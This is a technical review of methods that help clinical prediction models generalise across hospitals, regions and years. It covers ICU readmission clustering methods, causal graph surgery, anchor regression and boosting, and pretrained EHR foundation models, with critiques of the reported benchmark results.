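Yang and colleagues used eICU data to predict readmission to intensive care within 15 days. Their method, ManyDG, had an AUPRC of 0.726, compared with 0.717 for IRM and 0.704 for ordinary training. In the paper's appendix, the gain over IRM was compatible with chance (p = 0.15), and the gain over adversarial training was only borderline significant (p = 0.06).

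The researchers also split the data at random, so patients from the same hospitals could appear in both training and testing. The experiment therefore could not show whether the model would work at a new hospital.

The gains Yang and colleagues report may be real, but z is also unlikely to hold much of what is unique to each patient, because its direction barely differs between patients. Their appendix compares z between stays, using a similarity measure that is 1 when two lists point in exactly the same direction. For readmission, the average was 0.962 for stays by the same patient and 0.952 for stays by different patients, so the network removes almost the same direction for everybody. They explain that training rewards similarity within a patient but not differences between patients.

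eICU also limits the method. It has only about 1.44 stays per patient, so at least 56% of patients have one stay and cannot supply a pair of different stays.

### Learned clusters with a classifier for each

In the same year, *An Iterative Self-Learning Framework for Medical Domain Generalization* (Wu, Yao and colleagues) proposed SLDG, which looks for groups of similar patients. Its example is fever, which is ordinary in a viral infection but worrying in heart failure. A single model for all patients would have to average the two meanings.

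Grouping patients by every combination of age, diagnoses, treatments and drugs would create too many groups, so SLDG forms separate clusters for each type of information. The procedure is as follows:

- Train a network on the readmission task for 40 rounds, so that it produces one summary of each patient per type of information.
- Compress the summaries to two dimensions and split the patients into between 2 and 10 clusters. Choose the number with the best silhouette score, which is high when patients are close to their own cluster and far from the others.
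- Try to split each cluster into five, and keep only sub-clusters that have a better silhouette score and at least 500 patients.
- Train a small classifier for each cluster. A new patient's risk is a weighted average of the classifiers' answers, with more weight on the nearest clusters, averaged again over the types of information.
- Repeat the clustering every 20 rounds, three times in all.

SLDG needs no label for a new hospital because it assigns each patient there to the nearest clusters. IRM looks for one rule that holds everywhere, whereas SLDG lets the rule depend on the kind of patient and assumes that the same kinds recur across hospitals. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot help if new patients are too different from those it was trained on.

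In one study, models trained on eICU patients from the Northeast, West and South were tested on patients from the Midwest. For readmission within 15 days, predicted 12 hours after admission, the AUROC was 0.510 with ordinary training, 0.623 with SLDG and 0.677 for an oracle trained in the Midwest. Replacing SLDG's clustering with a standard method, with the same number of clusters, reduced its AUROC to 0.553. For death, the AUROCs for ordinary training, SLDG and the oracle were 0.803, 0.824 and 0.839, so there was much less to gain.

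### How UdonCare cuts the diagnosis tree

Clusters learned from data can change with the training sample and may have no medical meaning. UdonCare, the method in *Discovering Hierarchy-Grounded Domains with Adaptive Granularity for Clinical Domain Generalization* (2025, revised in 2026), groups patients by their ICD-9 diagnosis codes instead. These codes form a tree in which diseases of the circulatory system branch into groups such as heart failure, and these into specific codes. Groups at the top of the tree would be too coarse, while at the bottom nearly every patient would have a unique combination of codes, so UdonCare chooses the level separately for each branch.

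The program merges all the diagnoses from a patient's past admissions into one list and gives each diagnosis code a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For codes in the training data, the vector comes from the prediction network after 40 rounds of ordinary training. For other codes, it comes from a language model that reads the name of the disease.

Each parent in the tree gets the average of its children's vectors. If two codes in different parts of the tree have similar vectors, the program also moves the vector of their closest common ancestor towards theirs. It starts with the most similar pair and stops when the similarity falls below 0.3.

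**Scoring each group.** Every node n in the tree receives a score:

S(n) = exp(purity) + 0.5 · (coverage × depth)

Purity is the average similarity between the node and the codes beneath it. Coverage is the share of all codes that the node includes, and depth is its level divided by the number of levels. Purity dominates for most nodes. A node with 15 of several thousand codes covers less than 1% of them, so the second term adds almost nothing, while raising purity from 0.7 to 0.8 adds about 0.21.

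The program prunes from the bottom up. If a parent scores higher than all its children, the program keeps the parent and drops the children. If it scores lower than all of them, the program keeps the children. If it scores between them, the program marks the case as undecided. For example, if heart failure has a purity of 0.80 and its two subgroups have 0.75 and 0.70, the scores are about 2.23, 2.12 and 2.01, so heart failure stays as one group.

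The program can't try all 2ᴺ ways to settle N undecided cases. Instead, it goes through the cases in order and keeps only the few combinations with the best silhouette scores at each step.

A patient belongs to every group that contains one of their diagnoses, so one person can be in both the heart failure group and the diabetes group.

**Removing the group's influence.** A small network turns the patient's group memberships into a vector r. UdonCare uses the same projection as ManyDG to remove the part of the patient's features that points along r, and predicts readmission from the remainder. A second predictor uses the full features, and training pushes the two predictors towards agreement. The program rebuilds the groups every 20 rounds, three times in all.

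In the paper's example from the older Boston data, the level of grouping varied by condition. UdonCare kept heart failure as one mid-level group of 15 codes, placed essential hypertension in the broader group of hypertensive disease, and left acute rheumatic fever as individual codes because their vectors were scattered.

Diagnoses help predict readmission, so removing their influence could discard useful information. To test this, the paper compared the feature weights that best predicted readmission with those that best predicted the group. Their similarity was only 0.08, so the two kinds of information overlapped little. The second predictor, which keeps all the features, may also limit the loss.

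Adding more medical knowledge to UdonCare, in the form of the hierarchies for procedures and drugs, barely changed its results. For readmission, the number of groups rose from 438 to 1,097, and the share of patients with the same combination of groups as another patient fell from 89.4% to 53.8%.

### The same test region in two papers

UdonCare's eICU test has the same split as Wu and colleagues, with the Midwest as the unseen region, but uses only diagnosis and treatment codes. The table compares the two papers' readmission results.

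| Method | AUROC, Wu and colleagues | AUROC, UdonCare's test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.510 | 0.513 |
| MLDG | 0.525 | 0.543 |
| Adversarial training | 0.538 | 0.543 |
| IRM | 0.538 | 0.583 |
| ManyDG | 0.549 | 0.602 |
| SLDG | 0.623 | 0.595 |
| UdonCare | not tested | 0.621 |
| Oracle | 0.677 | 0.693 |

UdonCare and SLDG each come first in their own paper's test. UdonCare closes about 60% of the gap between ordinary training and the oracle, and SLDG closes about 68% in the test by Wu and colleagues, where its result is as good as UdonCare's. SLDG is well ahead of ManyDG in that test but slightly behind it in UdonCare's. ManyDG's AUROC differs by 0.053 between the two papers, more than UdonCare's lead over any of its three closest rivals. The inputs and settings of each experiment therefore matter as much as the choice among the better methods.

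The best models are also still weak. UdonCare's AUPRC was 0.184, where guessing would give about 0.10.

### Why gains appear here and not elsewhere

Earlier benchmarks on the same databases found almost no gain over ordinary training. When Zhang and colleagues trained models on the other eICU regions to predict deaths in the South, ordinary training did at least as well as an oracle. In Wild-Time, three of the stability algorithms did worse than ordinary training at predicting readmission at the Boston hospital.

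The choice of test region partly explains the gap of 0.167. Wu and colleagues ran a pilot study of all four regions and selected the Midwest because it had the largest gap. This is a reasonable way to find a hard test, but we can learn little from it about a typical hospital. The gap is too large to be chance, but the average over the four regions would be smaller. *Exploring Accurate and Transparent Domain Adaptation in Predictive Healthcare* also reports a large gap, in eICU tests that trained only on the Northeast and South and held out the West and Midwest together.

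The AUROC of 0.51 for ordinary training also needs explaining, because a model given even 12 hours of diagnoses, treatments and test results should do better than guessing. One possible reason is that readmission rates varied widely between regions. Wu and colleagues report that 10% of stays led to readmission in the Midwest, 11% in the South, 17% in the Northeast and 29% in the West, while death rates ranged only from 3% to 6%.

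Illness alone is unlikely to explain a nearly threefold difference in readmission. Wu and colleagues count each intensive care stay as a visit, so a patient whom staff move to an ordinary ward and back may count as readmitted without having gone home. Much of the difference could therefore come from how often staff move patients between units.

The West supplied about a third of the training stays and more than half of the readmissions. A model that only identified western patients, perhaps from the names of treatments or the choice of drugs, would have an AUROC of about 0.63 on the training regions and 0.5 in the Midwest. Validation on patients from the training regions would not reveal the problem, because the cue also predicts readmission there. The flag example in the previous section failed in a similar way. Methods that remove domain information ought to help with this kind of shift.

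One result counts against this explanation. Adversarial training with the regions as domains should remove exactly this cue, and it raised the AUROC only to about 0.54. Wu and colleagues think that regions are too coarse to serve as domains. Adversarial training is also difficult to tune, so its failure does not rule out the regional cue. A cheaper test would be to give each training region its own intercept:

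ln(p / (1 − p)) = a_region + f(x)

The intercepts would absorb the regional rates, so identifying the region would do less to improve f's fit. A developer could then set the intercept for the Midwest from its overall readmission rate. Neither paper reports this comparison. If adding the intercepts brought ordinary training close to 0.60, most of the apparent benefit of discovering patient groups would come from correcting for unequal rates.

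Baselines also depend on which patients a study includes. At the Boston hospital, Wu and colleagues used 156,549 patients and tested on those admitted after 2014. Ordinary training had an AUROC of 0.665 for readmission, 0.028 below the oracle. The UdonCare study used 49,558 patients with at least two admissions and tested on those admitted after 2017. Ordinary training scored 0.606 there, 0.079 below the oracle, and UdonCare reached 0.673. The larger gap leaves more room for a new method to show an improvement. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that careful tuning of ordinary training could remove such gaps on images. Both papers would benefit from a comparison with a well-tuned simpler model, such as boosted trees.

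Both papers found that methods using patient groups did better than those using regional labels on the Midwest test. This does not yet show that a hospital outside the test would benefit. A fairer trial would hold out each of the four regions in turn and give every method the same patients and inputs.

### Synthetic patients and causal-invariant features

*Fair and robust early readmission risk prediction from electronic health records* (Lu and Xu, 2026) presents a model meant to generalise from a single domain. The domains are racial groups instead of hospitals. The data come from a public collection of hospital stays by patients with diabetes at 130 US hospitals between 1999 and 2008. Lu and Xu trained on one group at a time and tested on the other three. The groups differ greatly in size, with 76,099 records for white patients, 19,210 for African American, 2,037 for Hispanic and 641 for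 Asian patients.

The model has two parts. A *diffusion model*, which learns to turn random noise into realistic examples, generates synthetic patients to fill out kinds of patient that are rare in the training group. A second network then divides each patient's features into parts meant to hold stable medical information, information that varies between groups, information about the outcome, and the final features for prediction. A penalty draws the final features of real and synthetic patients together:

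average of ‖z_real − z_synthetic‖², over all pairs of a real and a synthetic patient

Lu and Xu call the result "causal-invariant", though they acknowledge that the data cannot identify true causes. A more basic problem is that the generator learns from only one racial group, so its synthetic patients contain no information about how the links between features and readmission differ in another group. The penalty can make the model insensitive to differences between real and synthetic patients, but these need not resemble the differences between races. Because the penalty applies to all pairs, it also pushes the model to treat patients who are readmitted and patients who are not as similar, which works against the prediction.

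After training on African American patients, the model had AUROCs between 0.631 and 0.711 in the other groups, while five published methods scored between 0.429 and 0.508. Across all four training groups, most of the published methods' results were below 0.5. Reversing the ranking of a model with an AUROC of 0.35 would raise its AUROC to 0.65, so results this far below chance suggest a fault in how these methods were adapted to the data, and outperforming them is weak evidence that the model is good.

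The plain version of the model, without synthetic patients or the invariance module, is a better comparison. Trained on African American patients, it scored 0.644, 0.627 and 0.685 in the other groups, against 0.670, 0.631 and 0.711 for the full model. The full model's gain averaged about 0.02 over all twelve transfers. Gains were largest, up to 0.061, when the models were trained on white patients. When they were trained on Asian patients, the gain was at most 0.018, and the full model scored only between 0.536 and 0.575.

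Gains in accuracy were much larger, but they mostly reflect the threshold for flagging a patient. When trained on Asian patients, the plain model correctly classified only 10–11% of patients in the other groups. About 11% of stays in this collection led to readmission within 30 days, so the model must have been flagging almost everybody. The full model raised accuracy to 42–47%, still far below the roughly 89% that a model would reach by flagging nobody. Lu and Xu used a fixed threshold of 50%, which is a poor choice for an outcome this rare. Recalibration, or a threshold near the readmission rate, might have closed much of the accuracy gap without synthetic patients.

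## Intensive care data pooled from three continents

Almost every test of domain generalisation described so far used records from US hospitals. Models that predict death lost so little accuracy when applied in a different eICU region that domain generalisation algorithms had nothing to recover. Hospitals in Europe and China have also released intensive care records, and models lose much more accuracy when applied in a different country. These records therefore allow a harder test of whether a developer should pool the data, penalise unstable patterns, or train on local patients.

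### Moving models between Europe and the United States

Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, combined 334,812 intensive care stays from eICU, MIMIC-IV, HiRID (a database from one Swiss hospital) and a hospital in Amsterdam. They predicted death in intensive care once per stay, after 24 hours. Every hour, they predicted the onset of kidney injury and sepsis within the next six hours. Their neural networks received age, sex, height, weight and 48 measurements that change over time, mostly vital signs and laboratory results, but no diagnoses, drugs or procedures.

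Patients differed far more across these datasets than between two US regions. Surgical patients made up 72% of admissions in Amsterdam and 19% in eICU. Among the stays that qualified for each prediction, 15.8% ended in death in Amsterdam and 5.5% in eICU, while kidney injury occurred in 18.6% in Amsterdam and 41.7% in Boston.

When tested on data from the source they were trained on, the models had AUROCs of 0.838 to 0.869 for death, 0.823 to 0.866 for kidney injury and 0.749 to 0.824 for sepsis. At other sources the AUROC fell by as much as 0.200, with the largest drop in a kidney injury model trained on Amsterdam data and tested on eICU data.

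The sepsis model trained on eICU had an AUROC of 0.749 on eICU patients and 0.769 in Boston, where a model trained locally reached 0.824. Boston's patients were easier to rank, which hid the eICU model's shortfall of about 0.055. Differences in the definition of sepsis may account for part of this shortfall. eICU and HiRID have little or no data on microbiological cultures, so antibiotics alone counted as a suspected infection there, whereas the other two sources also required a culture.

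Models trained on three sources and tested on the fourth had about the same AUROC as the best single-source model, with some exceptions for kidney injury. This is an advantage because a developer cannot know in advance which single source will transfer best. However, the pooled models were often worse calibrated and tended to overestimate risk. Unequal outcome rates are a likely reason. Kidney injury occurred in 37% of stays in the three sources other than Amsterdam, twice the Amsterdam rate, so a model trained on those three would start from too high a baseline in Amsterdam.

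Rockenschaub and colleagues also compared pooled training (ERM) with CORAL, VREx, MLDG, GroupDRO and a newer algorithm, Fishr. Fishr penalises differences between sources in the variation of the training gradients, which determine how the network's weights are updated. The table gives the AUROC for kidney injury at a source that supplied no training data.

| Algorithm | Amsterdam | Switzerland | eICU | Boston |
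|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.856 | 0.683 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| CORAL | 0.851 | 0.713 | 0.723 | 0.822 |
| VREx | 0.802 | 0.754 | 0.656 | 0.746 |
| Fishr | 0.699 | 0.730 | 0.636 | 0.696 |
| MLDG | 0.840 | 0.682 | 0.743 | 0.825 |
| GroupDRO | 0.856 | 0.686 | 0.815 | 0.833 |

Unlike transfer between the eICU regions, transfer between these datasets reduced performance, so the algorithms had losses to recover. At the Swiss hospital, where ERM did worst, VREx closed about half of the gap between ERM and a locally trained model, which had an AUROC of 0.826. Everywhere else, VREx did much worse than ERM. Across all three outcomes, GroupDRO was the only algorithm that was never significantly worse than ERM, and it was significantly better in two of twelve comparisons.

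The results also suggest that eICU had been such an easy test because, with 208 hospitals in one database, nearly every hospital held out for testing has a similar one in the training data. The journal version, *The Impact of Multi-Institution Datasets on the Generalizability of Machine Learning* (Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, 2024), concludes that good performance at a new hospital still depended on having compatible hospitals in the training data.

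### Which relationships should travel

The algorithms in that comparison use only the data, while another line of research starts from medical knowledge about why two variables are associated. For example, vasopressors are drugs that raise blood pressure, and Londschien and colleagues expect this effect to be stable across hospitals. Patients who receive vasopressors also die more often, because doctors give them to the severely ill, but this association depends on who gets the drug. At a hospital that gives vasopressors to many moderately ill patients, a prescription would indicate a much smaller risk of death.

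*A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) describes a well-known case in which a model for predicting death from pneumonia learned that asthma lowered the risk, because the hospital tended to send pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The model was meant to help decide whom to admit, so it would have rated these patients as safe before they had received the care that protected them. If the data had recorded who went to intensive care, a model could have used that information and would not have depended on the admission policy.

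To find such problems in advance, a developer draws a causal graph, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and marks the arrows that may differ between hospitals. Any association that passes through a marked arrow is unstable. In *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2018), the example is a model that diagnoses lung cancer (T) from chest pain (C) and aspirin use (A). Smoking, which the records leave out, causes both lung cancer and heart disease, and doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers for that reason. Cancer causes chest pain and aspirin relieves it. The joint distribution is

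P(T, A, C) = P(T) · P(A|T) · P(C|T,A)

Only the middle factor depends on prescribing policy. The paper's method, *graph surgery*, deletes that factor and predicts from the other two.

Suppose that 10% of the patients at two hospitals have lung cancer. Among patients with cancer, 80% have chest pain without aspirin and 50% with it. Among the others, the figures are 20% and 10%. At hospital A, 60% of cancer patients and 30% of the others take aspirin, because doctors there give it to smokers. At hospital B, 30% of both groups take it. For a patient who takes aspirin and has chest pain, the risks are:

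| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| True risk of cancer | 53% | 36% |
| Ordinary model trained at A | 53% | 53% |
| Graph surgery | 36% | 36% |

The ordinary model's estimate is right at hospital A, where it was trained, but far too high at hospital B. Graph surgery gives the same estimate at both hospitals, which happens to be right at B but is far too low at A. The two hospitals differ only in whether aspirin use carries information about smoking.

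Leaving aspirin out of the inputs would not fully solve the problem, because aspirin also changes how many patients have chest pain. The risk for a patient with chest pain would still be 29% at A and 32% at B. Without graph surgery, the only fully stable option in this graph is to use neither input and give everyone a risk of 10%. But in these invented figures, dropping only aspirin leaves a difference of just three points, which many hospitals would accept.

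### Replacing a measurement with its untreated value

A related proposal keeps measurements that treatment has altered, but corrects them first. Subbaswamy and Saria (2018), in *Counterfactual Normalization*, remove every input whose association with the outcome is unstable, then add back an estimate of what some of those inputs would have been without treatment:

Y(untreated) = Y − estimated effect of the treatment on Y

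If a beta blocker lowers a patient's blood pressure by an estimated 15 points and the reading is 100, the model receives 115. The corrected value still reflects the disease, but no longer depends on which patients the local doctors treat. The method requires good estimates of treatment effects and assumes that these effects add up without interacting.

Subbaswamy and Saria tested the idea on 27,633 hospital patients, of whom 388 had sepsis that disturbed blood clotting. The measurement was the international normalised ratio (INR), which shows how slowly blood clots, and the treatments included blood thinners and transfusions. They created a shift by discarding 90% of the treated patients without sepsis from the training data, which made treatment a strong sign of sepsis. The table gives the AUPRC.

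| Model | Tested on data with the same distortion | Tested on undistorted data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Unstable inputs removed, INR corrected | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Corrected INR added to the ordinary inputs | 0.45 | 0.24 |

The corrected model was worse where the distortion persisted and better where it disappeared. In the last row, adding a stable input did not help while the unstable ones remained available, which matters for developers. The shift was artificial, and a specialist had drawn a graph with only a few variables, so the test shows that the method can work when the graph is right, but not how often real graphs are right.

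Simulations by Subbaswamy and colleagues showed the same trade-off. Ordinary regression had smaller errors in places close to the training data and much larger errors in places far from it.

Butler and colleagues turn this reasoning into a design procedure. The developer defines the prediction and where the model will run, draws the causal graph, checks whether enough stable inputs remain, and then chooses a method. In one of their examples, a model predicts whether dementia will be severe in two years, using a blood marker and prescriptions for donepezil, a drug for Alzheimer's symptoms. A cautious clinic prescribes donepezil only when symptoms are advanced, so a model trained there learns to associate the drug with imminent severe dementia. At a clinic that prescribes it at the first signs, the model would alarm patients by wrongly predicting severe dementia when their decline is years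 away.

By default, they drop the prescription and keep the marker. But they recommend testing how much the model's performance would drop if prescribing changed, and keeping the prescription as an input if the drop is small. They concede that causal graphs of real systems are often wrong or incomplete, and that changes in staffing or workflow may be hard to represent in a graph at all.

A complete graph is hard to specify for an intensive care model with more than a hundred inputs. *Anchor regression*, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues developed, only requires the developer to say which source each patient came from and decide how large a shift to guard against. Subbaswamy and colleagues object to having to choose a shift size, since a hospital's shift may exceed it. But in their one test on real data, which predicted bicycle rentals across seasons, graph surgery had the lowest error in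 three of eight comparisons, and anchor regression was best or tied for best in the other five.

### A penalty on each database's average error

Anchor regression changes ordinary least squares, the method that fits a line by minimising squared errors. Let rᵢ be the residual of patient i, the actual value minus the prediction. For each database e, let n be its number of patients and m their mean residual. The method minimises

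Σ over databases [ Σ rᵢ² + (γ − 1) · n · m² ]

The number γ, at least 1, sets the strength of the penalty. With γ = 1 the penalty vanishes and ordinary regression remains.

Suppose a model has mean residuals of +0.1 and −0.1 in two databases of 100 patients each, so its predictions are on average slightly too low in the first and slightly too high in the second. Each database contributes 100 × 0.1² = 1 to the sum that anchor regression multiplies by γ − 1, so the penalty is 2(γ − 1). Suppose also that the model's squared errors sum to 50, while a rival's sum to 54 but its mean residual is zero in both databases. The first model has the lower loss under ordinary regression. Under anchor regression, the rival has the lower loss when 2(γ − 1) exceeds 4, which happens when γ is above 3.

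The reason for this particular penalty becomes clear when the squared errors in a database are split into two parts:

Σ rᵢ² = Σ (rᵢ − m)² + n · m²

The first part is the scatter of patients' residuals around their database's average, and the second is the error that all its patients share. The penalty turns the second part into γ · n · m², which equals n · (√γ · m)². Anchor regression therefore minimises the error the model would have if every database's mean residual were √γ times as large as in the training data, or twice as large when γ = 4.

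In the vasopressor example, a model that treats the drug as a sign of severe illness will predict too much illness at a hospital that uses it freely and too little at one that reserves it for the sickest patients. The mean residuals at the two hospitals then have opposite signs, and the penalty pushes the model to put less weight on the drug. The penalty would have no effect on an unstable relationship that leaves the average error at zero in every database.

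Rothenhäusler and colleagues proved that, if the relationships are linear, the method minimises the worst-case error over new domains that shift in the same directions as the training databases, up to a size that γ sets. The guarantee does not cover hospitals that differ in other directions.

### Boosted trees without the guarantee

Straight lines suit medical data poorly, since both very low and very high values of a vital sign can be dangerous. Londschien and colleagues therefore applied the same penalty to gradient-boosted trees and called the result *anchor boosting*. Ordinary boosting fits each new tree to the current residuals. In anchor boosting, the target for patient i becomes

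rᵢ + (γ − 1) · m

where m is again the mean residual of the patient's database. If a patient's residual is 0.3, the database's mean is 0.1 and γ is 4, the next tree aims for 0.6 instead of 0.3. Patients from a database that the model underestimates as a whole get an extra push upwards.

After choosing where each tree splits the patients, the method calculates the values at the tree's ends, or leaves, that minimise the full penalised error. Versions that skipped this step became unstable when γ was 50 or more. For yes/no outcomes, the method replaces the squared error with a measure suited to probabilities, and the residual with a matching quantity.

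The proof for linear models does not carry over to anchor boosting, which has only a preliminary result for infinite γ and no formal link between a given γ and a given size of shift. Trees do offer some protection because they predict a constant beyond the range of the training data, whereas a linear model extrapolates linearly and may give absurd answers for a patient unlike any it was trained on.

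### Nine databases, six for training

Londschien and colleagues tested both versions on about 400,000 patients. The models predicted severe kidney injury within 48 hours and circulatory failure (low blood pressure with high lactate) within 8 hours. They also estimated lactate 4 hours ahead and creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, 24 hours ahead. The percentages in the table are the shares of hourly predictions that were followed by the event.

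| Database | Stays | Circulatory failure | Severe kidney injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, United States | 188,257 | 17.8% | 10.2% |
| MIMIC-IV, Boston | 93,679 | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| MIMIC-III, Boston, CareVue years | 34,154 | 13.4% | 5.0% |
| HiRID, Switzerland | 33,586 | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Salzburg, Austria | 27,115 | 3.9% | 4.1% |
| Amsterdam, Netherlands | 22,897 | 9.3% | 3.9% |
| Chicago area, 12 hospitals | 28,150 | 15.1% | 4.3% |
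| Zhejiang children's hospital, China | 13,516 | 1.2% | 3.8% |
| Zigong, China, patients with suspected infection | 2,583 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

The first six served as core databases, and for each one the team trained a model on the other five. The last three differed so much in their patients or recorded variables that the team used them only to test models trained on all six core databases.

For creatinine, anchor boosting with γ above 1 reduced the mean squared error by around 1% in eICU, the Swiss hospital, the CareVue years in Boston and the Chicago hospitals, and by around 3% at the Chinese children's hospital. The linear version reduced the error by between 1% and 3% in Salzburg, Zigong and the children's hospital. For severe kidney injury, the AUPRC rose by around 4% at the children's hospital and around 1% at some others. Predictions of lactate and circulatory failure improved for some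 databases but not all.

A 1% gain would reduce an error of 0.100 to 0.099, which no clinician would notice. Londschien and colleagues argue that such a gain matters more than it looks. They measure an outside model by the number of local patients a hospital would need to train an equally good model of its own. The best setting of γ roughly doubled that number for the CareVue years in Boston with boosted trees, and for eICU, Salzburg and Zigong with the linear version.

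The 3% at the children's hospital is less impressive by the same measure, because fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match the outside model there, with or without the penalty. Typical creatinine in that database was only about half the eICU level, as expected in children, who have less muscle. A model trained on adults starts from the wrong level, and a small number of local patients can correct that.

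These gains fit only loosely with the theory, which requires an anchor that nothing in the patient's stay has influenced. Hospitals assign diagnosis codes at the end of a stay, yet using these codes as the anchor instead of the database label still brought improvements. Londschien and colleagues take this as evidence that the method tolerates broken assumptions. It could also mean that the penalty works partly as general regularisation, for reasons the theory does not describe.

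Rockenschaub and colleagues found no dependable gain, but the two studies are compatible. A gain of about 1% would be hard to detect when the standard errors of the AUROCs were often 0.002 to 0.010. Londschien and colleagues also trained on five or six databases instead of three, and they gave their models drugs and other treatments as inputs, where relationships should be the most unstable according to the causal argument.

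### Choosing γ without seeing the new hospital

The percentages above are for a good setting of γ, which a developer would have to find without data from the new hospital. Developers usually hold out each training database in turn and pick the γ with the lowest average error on the held-out databases. This typically selected a γ between 1 and 4, which Londschien and colleagues consider reasonable for another ordinary adult unit but too small for the three unusual databases.

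Choosing γ to minimise the worst-case error has a problem that GroupDRO shares, though it seems closer to the method's purpose. Some databases are harder to predict than others, so the one with the largest error may be the noisiest rather than the most shifted.

A developer also cannot safely set γ from a guess about the size of the shift. Linear models with many inputs also need an ordinary penalty on large coefficients, and the two penalties interact. Making the ordinary penalty ten times stronger made the best γ about ten times smaller, and the researchers know of no explanation for this. With boosted trees, the results were too noisy to show a clear pattern.

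### Use the outside model, refit it or ignore it

Londschien and colleagues describe the out-of-distribution results as "rather poor", and expect a hospital to do much better with some patients of its own. To find out how many it needs, they drew samples of 25, 35, 50 and more patients from each database, 20 times for each size, and compared three options. Which one is best changes as the local data grow:

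- With very few local patients, use the outside model unchanged.
- With more, refit the outside model on them.
- With many, train a new model on local patients alone and ignore the outside data.

For a linear model, refitting means minimising

Σ (yᵢ − xᵢβ)² + α · Σ (βⱼ − bⱼ)²

over the local patients, where b holds the outside model's coefficients. A large α keeps the new coefficients β close to the old ones, and a small α lets the local data decide. For boosted trees, the program keeps every split and changes only the values at the leaves. If the outside model has 0.10 at a leaf, the local patients who reach it suggest 0.20, and the old value keeps a weight of 0.8, the new value is 0.12. Leaves that no local patient reaches stay as they were.

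Refitting is a middle option between recalibration and training from scratch. The boosted models had 1,000 trees with up to eight leaves each, so refitting could adjust up to 8,000 values, too many to estimate from a few hundred patients without keeping them close to the old values. Data from local patients also make γ easier to choose, since the developer can test different values on them.

For every core database except Salzburg, a local model needed training data from about 1,500 to 15,000 patients, depending on the outcome, to match the unchanged model trained on outside data. Once a hospital had between 10,000 and 50,000 patients, the outside data added nothing, even with refitting. A local model would likewise need several thousand patients to match ICareFM, a large pretrained model built on similar data.

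Outside data were much less useful for Salzburg, as they were for the Chicago hospitals, and least useful for the children's hospital. For lactate and creatinine there, data from hundreds of thousands of other patients were about as useful as data from 100 local patients.

The upper limits are less certain than the lower ones. Only eICU and MIMIC-IV have more than 50,000 patients, so the researchers had to extend the curves for the other databases beyond the data. They also split each database at random by patient, which hides changes over time. A hospital collecting about 2,400 usable patients a year, the rate in Guo and colleagues' Boston study, would need about four years to reach 10,000 patients and more than twenty to reach 50,000. By then, the hospital would have changed since its oldest records were made. The random split therefore probably makes local data look more valuable than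 they would be in practice.

A simpler local model can lower the thresholds. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* also tested models of different complexity with varying amounts of local data from Boston and from Dresden, Germany. Outside models were useful only when there was little or no local data. Simple and moderately complex models trained locally did best with small or medium amounts, and complex models did better only with large amounts. A small hospital should therefore compare an outside model with a plain regression trained on its own patients, as well as with the same complex method trained locally.

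The choice of outcome matters as much as the number of patients. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* tested models that predict whether a child in hospital will need intensive care or routine care in several future periods. The models had performed very well on independent data from many institutions but did much worse at a single site. Models built at that site with the same method and inputs did very well. The difference probably arises because a child's place of care depends on free beds, staffing and local protocols as well as on illness. Creatinine and lactate follow the same physiology everywhere, so records from other hospitals are more likely to help predict them than to help predict a decision that each hospital makes in its own way.

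## Models pretrained on millions of patient records

A hospital that refits an outside model on its own patients needs data on their outcomes and must repeat the process for each new outcome it wants to predict. EHR foundation models are meant to reduce both the outcome data needed and the repeated work, because one pretrained network can be used for many predictions. Whether such a model's performance also holds up better at a new hospital or in a later year depends on what it learns in pretraining.

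### How a record becomes a prediction

Guo and colleagues built such a model for their 2023 study of change over time at Stanford's hospitals. They turned each patient's history into a sequence of days, each with its codes for diagnoses, tests, drugs and procedures. To every code they added the broader categories above it, so a patient with earwax blocking both ears also had the codes for blocked earwax and for disorders of the outer ear. A neural network compressed everything up to a given day into a summary R, a list of 800 numbers, and used R to predict the codes of the next recorded day. For each code c,

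P(c appears next) = σ(v_c · R)

Here v_c is a list of numbers that the network learns for the code, v_c · R is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns that sum into a probability. The record already contains the right answer, so nobody has to label the data.

After pretraining, the researchers froze the network, calculated R for each hospital patient at the moment of prediction and fitted an ordinary logistic regression:

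ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + w · R

The predictions of death and of a long stay use the same R but different values of a and w, so each outcome adds only 801 numbers to estimate, compared with 42 million in the largest network.

### What pretraining can and cannot protect against

If a hospital stops using one of its codes for heart failure, a model with one feature per code loses that feature. A pretrained network has learned which codes tend to occur together, so it may still compute nearly the same summary R of the patient from their diuretics, heart scans and earlier admissions. Guo and colleagues suggest that a link between such a summary and an outcome is less likely to be accidental than a link between a single code and the outcome.

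The values of a and w in the logistic regression formula come from past outcomes in one place, so the classifier still needs recalibration when risks or outcome rates change, however good R is.

A pretrained model can also learn a hospital's local habits. The next entry in a record is often a doctor's order or a billing code, so the model can predict it well by learning how one hospital orders and bills. Zheng (2026), in *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*, warns that pretraining on raw records can build such habits into the model. Every classifier fitted on top would then inherit them.

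### Trained on 2009 to 2012, tested up to 2021

Guo and colleagues pretrained a network on Stanford records from 2009–2012 and fitted classifiers on inpatients from the same years. They then tested the classifiers out of distribution, on data from 2013–2016 and 2017–2021, without training them on outcomes from after 2012. For comparison, they fitted logistic regressions to conventional features recording which codes had appeared in each of four periods before the prediction.

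The conventional models became clearly worse at predicting stays of seven days or more and transfers to intensive care. The table shows how far their AUROC fell from its 2009–2012 level.

| Outcome | Period | Conventional features | Pretrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long stay | Average of both later periods | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Transfer to intensive care | 2017–2021 | 8.0% | 3.3% |
| Readmission within 30 days | 2017–2021 | 4.4% | 7.3% |

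The paper reports an average fall of 3% for the pretrained network and 7% for the conventional models after five to nine years, but these averages seem to cover only long stays and intensive care. The pretrained network ranked patients better than the conventional models in every period for three of the four outcomes, including death in hospital. For readmission, it did not rank them better in any period, even 2009–2012.

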